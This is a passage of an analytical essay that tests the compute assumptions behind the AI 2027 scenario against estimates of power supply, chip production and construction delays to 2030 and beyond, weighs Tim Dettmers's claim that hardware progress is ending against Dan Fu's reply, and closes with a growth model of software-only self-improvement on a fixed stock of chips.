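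The companies have also used their chips differently from the scenario in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that, as of early 2026, no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were far from certain, because the real figures are secret. In the scenario, OpenBrain was by then finishing a run four times the size of its previous one.

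Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products, whereas Dean had expected customers to use about 30% in the scenario. A company with that split could move even more chips to research in 2027 than OpenBrain does, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for them.

Experiments may have less room to grow than AI 2027 assumes. Dean guessed that they used only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and that training runs used 40%. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of that year's research spending, which suggests that experiments used much more than 4%, although the remainder also includes unreleased models and data generation. If so, raising their share to 35% would give OpenBrain a smaller increase, and its AI researchers would need new chips sooner.

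## How much power and how many chips can be built by 2030

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* assumed there would be enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), published eight months before the scenario, had examined whether anyone could supply it. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest run so far had used roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI concluded that a company could probably carry out a run that large.

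*AI 2027* depends on large training runs happening sooner than that trend implies. In its scenario, OpenBrain has put 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP into its best model by the end of 2027. At fourfold annual growth from 2024, a run of that size would come in 2029.

### Four limits on a training run

The study covers four possible limits: power, chips, training data and delays within a training run. For each, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the share that one company could devote to a single run. They then calculated how many FLOP that would allow in two to nine months.

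The researchers based their power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But they expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts.

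A single campus might supply 1 to 5 GW. A company could get more by linking several campuses, and the study estimates how much in four steps:

- US data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW, which growth of 15% a year would raise to 90 GW by 2030.
- Ordinary computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI.
- The best-supplied company might control a third of the 30 GW.
- It might put 80% of its share into one training run, which makes 8 GW.

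Every step is uncertain, so the final range is 2 to 45 GW.

Linked campuses have to exchange updates after each batch of training data. Even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, distance adds only about a tenth of a second to each exchange, which would allow 240 million exchanges in a 300-day training run. The volume of data is a bigger problem. The best network switch of 2024 would have needed five seconds to send one update for a model with 16 trillion parameters, limiting the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The researchers expected companies to install enough switches and fibre to raise that limit at least tenfold, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

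Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the same two manufacturing stages that Dean later relied on, limit chip production. The study projects that production will grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its middle projection, one company could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to training in 2030, five times as many as the run needs.

Text is scarcer, with about 500 trillion tokens on the web, some 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. By a common rule of thumb, a developer with 30 times as much text should also make the model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times the compute. The text would therefore run out at about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, short of the target. Images, video and audio could fill the gap if models learn as much from them as the researchers guessed. The researchers left synthetic data out of the estimate, though they thought relying on it would only roughly double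 the compute a model needs.

The most distant limit comes from delays within the training run. A batch of data must pass through a model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, before the next batch can start. On 2024 hardware, this took at least 110 millionths of a second per layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size the batches can't all be processed within nine months.

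| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked campuses | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the limit most likely to stop the run, and the low end of its estimated range is a tenth of the target. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it limits the power supply to what utilities and analysts were already forecasting. The researchers calculated that paying for its own gas plants would have added about 20% to what a company spent on chips in 2024, rising to 40% by 2030. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford the plants, and building them in time is the harder problem. In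 2024 the researchers thought a large expansion would take three to five years from the decision to start.

### A hundred gigawatts

Epoch AI then worked with EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, to forecast AI's power needs. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, chips and data centres become 33% to 52% more efficient, and training runs last 10% to 20% longer. Dividing the growth in compute by the gains in efficiency and run length means that power demand grows 2.3 to 2.9 times a year. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025 and would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The forecast leaves out limits on supply, and EPRI says it is unclear whether even 10 GW would be feasible.

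For AI as a whole, the starting point was about 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. Four ways of projecting that figure gave these results:

| Assumption | Annual growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power needs of installed chips follow their recent trend | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Chipmakers expand production aggressively | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Big technology companies' spending grows as it did in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
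| Their spending follows Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

In the last two rows, the growth rate applies to spending. In the bottom row, spending hardly grows, but AI's power capacity still increases sixfold because one year's investment at the 2025 level, $371 billion, buys about 10 GW, as much as the whole world had at the start. An estimate of 60 GW therefore doesn't depend on an exponential trend continuing, although reaching 100 GW would require companies to spend at a higher rate than in 2025. A worldwide total of 100 GW would be only just enough to run the one training cluster that Aschenbrenner imagined for 2030.

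The starting point of 10 GW now looks low. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW. Part of the difference is timing, since the 10 GW figure is for the beginning of that year. The higher figure also assumes that every chip sold is running at full power, and multiplies the chips' own power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The Decoder reported "over 10 gigawatts" for roughly the same chips, probably without the multiplier, since 30 divided by 2.5 is 12. Starting from 30 GW, AI's capacity would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach 100 GW four years later, roughly half the rate in the first row of the table.

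The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. According to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' electricity use rose by 17% that year, while global electricity demand rose by 3%. The agency expects data centres to double their use by 2030 and those focused on AI to triple theirs. Despite the gap between a threefold and a tenfold increase, the two forecasts may differ more in their figures for the present than in those for 2030, because three times 30 GW is 90 GW. The comparison is loose, because the IEA counts electricity used and EPRI counts capacity.

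A figure of 50 GW for the US also fits newer estimates. If the chips drew 70% of that on average, they would use about 7% of the electricity the country now produces. Other data centres use 3% to 4%, which would bring the total to about 10% or 11%. Energy Central reports that the institute's 2026 scenarios have all US data centres using 9% to 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than two years earlier.

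### The sites of 2026

By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. The record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Extending that trend from New Carlisle's 1.037 GW in November 2026 gives about 3.6 GW in spring 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, would have only 2.26 GW.

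At Colossus 2's efficiency, 2.26 GW running for nine months would deliver about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is slightly more than OpenBrain's best model takes, and a quarter of the run judged feasible for 2030 in the 2024 study. Better chips and links to other campuses would close some of the gap. The five largest planned sites would have a total of 9.1 GW of computing equipment by 2028, but they serve five competing developers, so nobody could use all of them for one training run.

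The supply of chips is further ahead than the supply of power. The 2024 study estimated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one company to train with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming the company gets a fifth of them. The world had over 15 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2027. Even at 60% a year, it would do so by the end of 2029.

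### What delays construction

Many data center sites are behind schedule. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a Bloomberg count showing that builders had started on only a third of the 12 GW of American campuses planned for 2026.

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators mostly take applications in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can wait behind several that matter less. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

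Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. Musk's company, for example, uses dozens of portable turbines around Memphis. But Horton reports that waits of more than five years are now common for large turbines, and that portable ones take longer to get as more data centres try to use them. The large gas plants of 2030 will therefore have to use turbines that have already been ordered.

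High-voltage transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and a large site, have become just as hard to get. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that delivery could take up to two years, and Horton puts recent waits at five years or more. Manufacturers make each transformer to order and have good reason to expand cautiously. Power companies added more than 200 GW of American power plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand collapsed. By 2005 ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, was closing factories and had cut a tenth of the staff in that business. A manufacturer that builds a factory for the AI boom risks the same outcome if the boom ends too soon.

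These waits undermine the most optimistic part of the 2024 study, which assumed that gas plants took less than two years to build, so a company short of power could pay for more. With five-year waits for the equipment, a decision in 2027 to build more gas plants adds little power before 2032.

Memory chips could limit the supply of processors before power does. In 2024 manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. They were doubling or tripling output that year, but largely by converting a limited number of production lines from ordinary memory. One analyst firm expected output to grow by 45% a year until 2028. If that rate lasted until 2030, annual output would be about nine times its 2024 level, but this growth would still be much slower than the rate at which AI companies have been adding compute.

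Money is a less immediate problem. The IEA says that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend 75% more in 2026. Horton cites an estimate of $800 billion a year for AI data centres across the whole industry. At the 2025 price of about $37 billion per gigawatt, that buys 22 GW a year. Adding four years of this to the 30 GW of 2025 gives about 116 GW. Some of the money will go to replacing old chips, but companies could get close to 100 GW by 2030 without raising their spending again, provided the equipment arrives.

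Raising investment in computing much further would be harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch still found that financing was unlikely to be the next constraint on compute. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of the US economy, and that share can't keep doubling for long.

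Delays caused by local opposition are the hardest to forecast. New York state has placed a moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal one for sites above 20 megawatts. Opponents object to the noise and pollution of gas turbines, to carbon emissions and to AI itself. Developers can avoid one state's moratorium by building in another state, but a federal moratorium would block every new large AI site in the United States, which had 42% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2025, twice China's share (Axios, 2026).

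### Whether electricity is running out

Gillett and Horton both think that power is holding back AI. Gillett argues that America has enough electricity but can't get it to the right places. Horton, who spent eight years in the UK government's energy department, argues that AI will outgrow the grid unless companies invest far more in energy now.

US figures support Gillett for the rest of this decade. American power stations could produce about 1,200 GW if they all ran at once, but in 2023 they averaged 477 GW. Not all of the difference is available, since solar panels produce nothing at night and many plants are kept in reserve for the hottest afternoons. Still, supplying 50 GW for AI would raise average output by only about a tenth. Worldwide, data centres use about 1.5% of electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

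Much of the strain on electricity supply is local. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues expect data centres to use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. Virginia is the only state where data centres already use more than 20%, but in their middle scenario eight states exceed that level by 2030.

Gillett proposes changing the rules for connecting to the grid. A data centre that runs on its own batteries or generators for a few hours when demand peaks puts much less strain on the network, but the present rules take little account of this. If grid operators let such sites connect sooner, the sites could use capacity that sits idle for most of the year. This would probably be the cheapest way to get more power by 2030 because it needs few new power stations, though it would still need transformers.

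Some people in the energy industry want to bypass the grid and run data centres on private networks of solar panels and batteries, which factories can produce quickly. Horton accepts that this could work for a 100-megawatt site but thinks it would fail at a gigawatt, because a private network that large needs the same made-to-order transformers as the public one. Her objection is weaker if a company can split its work among many small sites. Running the finished model for customers is easy to split up. Training is harder, but according to EPRI, Google has reportedly built training clusters from data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. It is still unknown whether a company could combine dozens of small sites into one large training run.

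### From 50 GW to 500 GW

Horton's argument is more convincing for the 2030s. If the capacity of American AI data centres grows from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, the same growth rate would bring it to 500 GW in 2035. At full capacity, those data centres would use 4,380 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the country now produces. At 70% of capacity, they would use about 3,070 terawatt-hours, or nearly three-quarters of current production.

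Growth of this kind means a 58% increase every year. At $37 billion per gigawatt, it would look like this:

| Year | US AI capacity | Added during the year | Cost of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50 GW | | |
| 2031 | 79 GW | 29 GW | $1.1 trillion |
| 2032 | 126 GW | 46 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 2033 | 200 GW | 74 GW | $2.7 trillion |
| 2034 | 315 GW | 116 GW | $4.3 trillion |
| 2035 | 500 GW | 184 GW | $6.8 trillion |

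The trend probably breaks somewhere in the middle of the table. During the gas boom of 2000 to 2010, the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year, and AI alone would already require more new capacity than that in 2031. The addition for 2035 is close to everything that power companies built between 2000 and 2005. Money runs short at about the same time. The spending in the last row is more than a fifth of the American economy's current output of roughly $30 trillion a year. AI might by then be making the economy grow much faster, but a forecast that relies on this assumes that very capable AI will arrive before the 500 GW is built.

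Horton sees three possible outcomes. Companies could start investing now in the energy supply of the 2030s, the country could decide that training more capable models isn't a priority, or progress could slow without anyone choosing it. An unplanned slowdown is the most likely if nothing changes, because with five-year waits, companies would have to order equipment for 2032 before they knew whether they would need it.

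AI compute would keep growing if power construction fell below the trend, but more slowly. If builders added 25 GW a year for AI after 2030, the average rate during the gas boom, capacity would reach 175 GW in 2035, about a third of the amount in the table. If computing per watt also kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the rate EPRI uses, American AI compute would grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, which is about a quarter slower in logarithmic terms.

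### How a slowdown changes the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach a given ability if compute grew more slowly. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending of compute on training and experiments had also grown at a roughly constant rate. Their model has two equations:

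horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments, with β measuring how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles down to growing at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute grow together, the result is:

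growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so each doubling of compute brings about 0.9 doublings of the horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. In this model, better algorithms can't make up for missing chips, because finding better algorithms also takes chips.

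One test of part of the model used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that vary in size but share training methods. If the model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, and most of the horizons in it are estimates from other benchmarks.

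The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which compute growth stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. The slowdown moves that date to 2033. It delays month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven years, but week-long tasks at 50% by only two. Allowing for the flattening among the largest models increases the delay for week-long tasks to seven years.

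A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away at the normal pace takes two years to reach, and one that was five years away takes ten.

The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's budget, and a power shortage could have a milder effect. If compute growth fell by about a quarter after 2030, as in the example of 25 GW a year, the horizon's growth in the model would also slow by a quarter. A milestone due in 2033 would then slip by about a year. But the forecast is also based on computing per dollar continuing to improve at its 2018–2025 rate, so any slowdown in chip design would add to the delay.

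Whitfill and colleagues' most important assumption is that research labour is never the constraint, which they acknowledge rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving the growth of compute still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%. But a company with AI researchers could multiply its research labour far faster than that. In this version of the model, labour counts for about twice as much as experimental compute in finding better algorithms, so AI researchers could offset much of a chip shortage.

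METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that some of this is already happening. If the estimate is right, progress no longer depends only on compute, and the delays in the 2025 forecast are probably too long. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was growing but was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. A company in that position would still slow down if it stopped getting more chips.

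If the rate of progress halved at the start of 2028, a forecast of automated AI research in 2027 wouldn't change. Kokotajlo's April median for an AI that matches top experts would move from mid-2029 to the start of 2031, and Lifland's from mid-2033 to the start of 2039. Power limits alone seem unlikely to slow progress that early, and these figures overstate the delay because both forecasters already expect compute to grow more slowly. But the same shortage would still delay Lifland's forecast by almost four times as many years as Kokotajlo's.

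## Tim Dettmers's argument that hardware progress is ending

Forecasts of computing supply in 2030 assume that each generation of chips will do more per watt and per dollar than the last. EPRI expects efficiency to rise by 33% to 52% a year. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks most of this improvement is over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post of 10 December 2025, he argued that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left before it became physically infeasible, and that superintelligence is a fantasy. He criticized rationalists and effective altruists for treating computation as abstract, with no physical limits.

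Dettmers knows the hardware well. He developed widely used methods for running large models in less memory, and he says Nvidia built some of his findings into its Blackwell chips.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

A chip must move a number from memory to its arithmetic circuits before it can compute with it. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small store of memory on the processor itself. Its several levels all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are further away. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 5,000 times as many as an H100, but no memory could supply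 it with data fast enough.

The H100 already has this problem. According to Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations*, it can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit number. When a language model writes text for one person, the chip reads each parameter again for every token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. If 25 people share the chip, it can read each parameter once for all of them, but it still uses about 8% of its capacity. Training processes many tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit there, as *NVIDIA GPU Hardware for Deep Learning* explains.

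Dettmers also thinks there is little left to gain from redesigning the models. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes with information in one place and collects related information from further away. He considers it "close to physically optimal" because it does both in about the simplest way possible, but he doesn't calculate how close it is. GPT-2 was a transformer too, and by 2026 developers could match it with a 700th of the training compute, so the basic design left a lot of room for improvement.

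He extends the argument to brains. An animal can support only as many neurons as its diet can fuel, and he thinks humans have reached the limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough food for two larger brains. Even if he is right, that limit comes from the human gut, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

The comparison also suggests that much more efficient computers are possible. Brower (2025), in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen*, pointed out that a brain needs tens of watts, while the best AI systems need megawatts. Dettmers had addressed this in an earlier forum comment (posted as tim_dettmers), where he argued that silicon as dense as a brain would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it. He also called 3D memory "almost not economically viable", but high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips in layers, is now standard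 in AI chips, and he lists it himself among the improvements that drove progress.

### Improvements that work only once

Dettmers claims that GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, designers have relied on features they could add only once.

| Feature | What it does | Why the gain runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers | Each step halves the data to move and store | Few bits remain to remove |
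| Tensor Cores | Multiply whole blocks of numbers together | Most of a model's arithmetic already runs on them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Puts stacked memory next to the processor | Memory can make this move only once, though it can still get faster |
| Tensor Memory Accelerator | Fetches data while the processor computes | Once fetching and computing overlap, no more waiting can be hidden this way |

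Shorter numbers have been especially valuable because they speed up both memory access and arithmetic. Halving the length lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers per second, and according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, it also doubles arithmetic speed on Nvidia's 2018 chips. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore gives up to four times the speed. But at most two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and they would reduce the number of possible values from 16 to four and then to two.

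To preserve accuracy, engineers give each small block of numbers a shared scale. Dettmers had studied which number lengths and block sizes work best, and he concluded that the best combinations were already in the hardware. Any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

Less than a year later, Dettmers (2026) went well below 4 bits himself, announcing in *dlab Open Source Week* that his lab had run a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per parameter, in about a tenth of the memory that 16-bit numbers need. He described the output as high-quality, though this is his lab's own assessment. The result is consistent with his claim about trade-offs, because he reported a saving in memory, not more efficient arithmetic. Giving up some arithmetic efficiency to save memory is worthwhile when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, but it helps much less with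 training.

### What the data on chips show

Some evidence supports the 2018 date. SemiAnalysis reports that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at its usual pace by the late 2010s. But computing power kept rising quickly through better packaging, stacked components and specialised designs. The 2026 study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* similarly found that performance gains in newer GPUs have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use.

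Two Nvidia chips show the pattern on a small scale. The V100, from 2017, sold for around $7,500, and the A100, from 2020, for around $10,000, according to street prices collected by The Next Platform. By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 is only about 1.2 times as fast at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it gave slightly less performance per dollar. With 16-bit numbers on Tensor Cores, it is 2.5 times as fast and gave nearly twice the performance per dollar. Dettmers is right that the gains came from Tensor Cores and 16-bit numbers, but AI developers still benefited from them.

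The annual rates below convert Epoch AI's doubling times and compare them with hardware from 2026.

| Measure | Period | Annual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI chips | 2010–2023 | 35% |
| Speed per dollar | 2010–2023 | 39% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2010–2023 | 18% |
| 8-bit computing per watt, H100 to Colossus 2 | 2022–2026 | About 14% |
| Computing per dollar, GPT-4's cluster to Colossus 2 | 2022–2026 | About 12% |

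The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. At those rates, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth grows nearly fourfold every decade. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. The last two rows are rougher, but they suggest that improvement has slowed a lot when the length of the numbers stays the same.

Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't support, would roughly double the gain in computing per watt over those four years, bringing the improvement to about 35% a year, just inside the range EPRI uses. EPRI's forecast therefore looks reasonable for the recent past, but designers can't double efficiency this way many more times. This limit is Dettmers's strongest point, and it holds even though he exaggerates when he says GPUs no longer improve.

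Prices are a less reliable guide to hardware progress than watts, because they depend on demand as well as engineering. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel argues that an H100 was worth more in early 2026 than three years earlier. A chip can hold its price because chips are scarce or buyers have found better uses for them, even as its successors improve.

### How much scaling is left

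Dettmers is pessimistic because he thinks linear progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Materials and equipment take up space and get in each other's way. Ideas overlap too, so refining an existing idea adds much less than discovering an independent one. His example is physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have produced few answers about dark matter. Whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does in Thorstad's similar argument about intelligence.

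Dettmers says that linear progress in AI requires exponentially more computing, but that roughly linear spending used to be enough because GPUs improved exponentially. He argues that GPUs have now stopped improving, so costs must grow exponentially to sustain the same progress.

But costs were already growing exponentially. The compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while computing per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.4. The cost of the largest run must therefore have grown nearly threefold a year, and better chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about six and a half years. If chips stopped improving and developers still wanted four times the compute each year, it would take about five years. This would bring the financial limit forward by about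 18 months, which is a serious loss but doesn't put the limit in 2027.

If chips stopped improving, physical compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this would slow progress by about 30%, so a milestone otherwise five years away would take a little over seven.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is also a vice-president at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has a commercial interest in the answer. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He expected the next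 tenfold gain to come from better software designed together with the hardware, with 4-bit training as one source.

Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but his gains can also be made only once. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, though no real training run reaches 100%. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gain would cover about 14 months of growth, and the full tenfold gain about 20. This would roughly double the time Dettmers allows, but would not change what happens afterwards.

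For finished models, Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same problem. The memory wall lowers utilisation because the arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data. In the two men's debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the burden of moving data and Fu stressed the performance left unused. Software can reuse each number more often before fetching another, and a company with more customers can serve more of them at once, but neither method makes the memory itself faster.

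Fu also points out that the models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to produce results. Capability could therefore keep rising for some time after chips stopped improving. Dettmers himself forecasts another year or two of scaling, so a good model in 2026 wouldn't show which of them is right.

### Robots and self-improvement

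The claim in the post's title depends largely on an unusual definition of AGI. Dettmers says true AGI must be able to do physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He thinks robots will have little effect because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. He adds that factories are already automated and that the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, aren't worth much.

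A commenter called dirk bruere suggested caring for elderly people and those with dementia, which would be worth a great deal. Dettmers's account also contains a tension, because if physical work is the largest part of the economy and people still do much of it, automating what they do should be valuable.

None of this affects the AI Futures Project's dates, since its definition of AGI covers only cognitive work. A machine that did every desk job would still fail Dettmers's test, which also requires physical work. His argument about chips doesn't depend on robots, so it deserves an answer under either definition.

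His case against superintelligence doesn't depend on them either. He thinks an AI that improved itself would face the same diminishing returns as everyone else, so it would fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier much further. In his view, it couldn't speed up the development and testing of new memory, and it would find little left to improve in transformers and the software that runs them. He adds that people who believe in superintelligence often assume GPUs will improve infinitely. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* don't assume that, but they do assume several more years of better chips, which he can reasonably dispute.

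Dettmers is most convincing about memory factories, where equipment and testing take time however clever the designer is. His recent work makes his claim about software harder to accept. By September 2026, his lab could tell an AI agent to speed up the low-level code that runs a model, then leave it to work without further instructions. He wrote that agents had cut year-long projects to weeks or even days. This is a large effect from systems well short of superintelligence, though it isn't runaway self-improvement.

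### The first year

Nvidia began shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, in August 2026. A Rubin chip draws about 1.9 times as much power as a B200, and when Nvidia launched the platform in January, it advertised 3.5 times the B200's speed for training with 4-bit numbers. If Rubin reaches that speed in use, computing per watt rose by about 80% in one generation without a switch to shorter numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully.

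Such claims call for caution. In *The Reticle Limit*, a post on his personal blog, Anderson (2026) calculates that one marketed thirtyfold leap between generations reflected a 47% improvement in the hardware. Dettmers had also made an exception for better memory and packaging, and expected improvements in how chips work together within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, the first Rubin racks hold 72 chip packages, the same number as in the previous generation.

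Developers are also still adding chips. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 60 GW of data centres under construction. Patel expects the main constraint on AI computing by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. That would limit how many chips can be made, but each chip could still get better.

AI capability has not slowed either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, with no more meaningful improvements after it, but that now looks wrong.

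His main prediction is still open, because the two years don't end until December 2027. The index also doesn't distinguish the effect of more computing from that of better software, and Dettmers never ruled out progress from software. Its steady rise is consistent with his rule about linear progress, since companies were increasing their computing power exponentially over the same period. His forecast would look much better if the index flattened in 2027 while companies kept up that exponential growth.

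## Self-improvement through software with a fixed stock of chips

Dettmers's argument is mainly about chips, but a software-only intelligence explosion would not need better or additional chips. As AI systems doing research find ways to run AI with less compute, more of them can run on the same chips. Power demand would stay roughly flat, because a chip working at full speed draws about the same amount of electricity regardless of how good its software is.

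In *AI 2027*, Dean had OpenBrain running 600,000 AI researchers on about 0.6 GW. If better software halved the computing each one needs, the company could run 1.2 million on the same power, and after ten halvings about 600 million. But the extra researchers have to keep finding improvements and test their ideas on the chips the company already has.

### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain why steady technological progress has needed ever more researchers. Applied to AI software, it is:

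dA/dt = d × L^k × A^(1−b)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and d is how productive each researcher is. The exponent k, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If k is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same team's percentage rate of improvement falls by about 30% each time algorithmic efficiency doubles.

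With a fixed human staff, growth therefore fades. But once AI can do the research as well as people can, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. A company with computing power C has

L = C × A

and putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = d × C^k × A^(1+k−b)

C is fixed, so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent of A. If k equals b, the exponent is 1 and efficiency grows exponentially. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if k is larger than b and falls if k is smaller.

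Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this model describes an "efficiency explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. Real systems could improve in both ways, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

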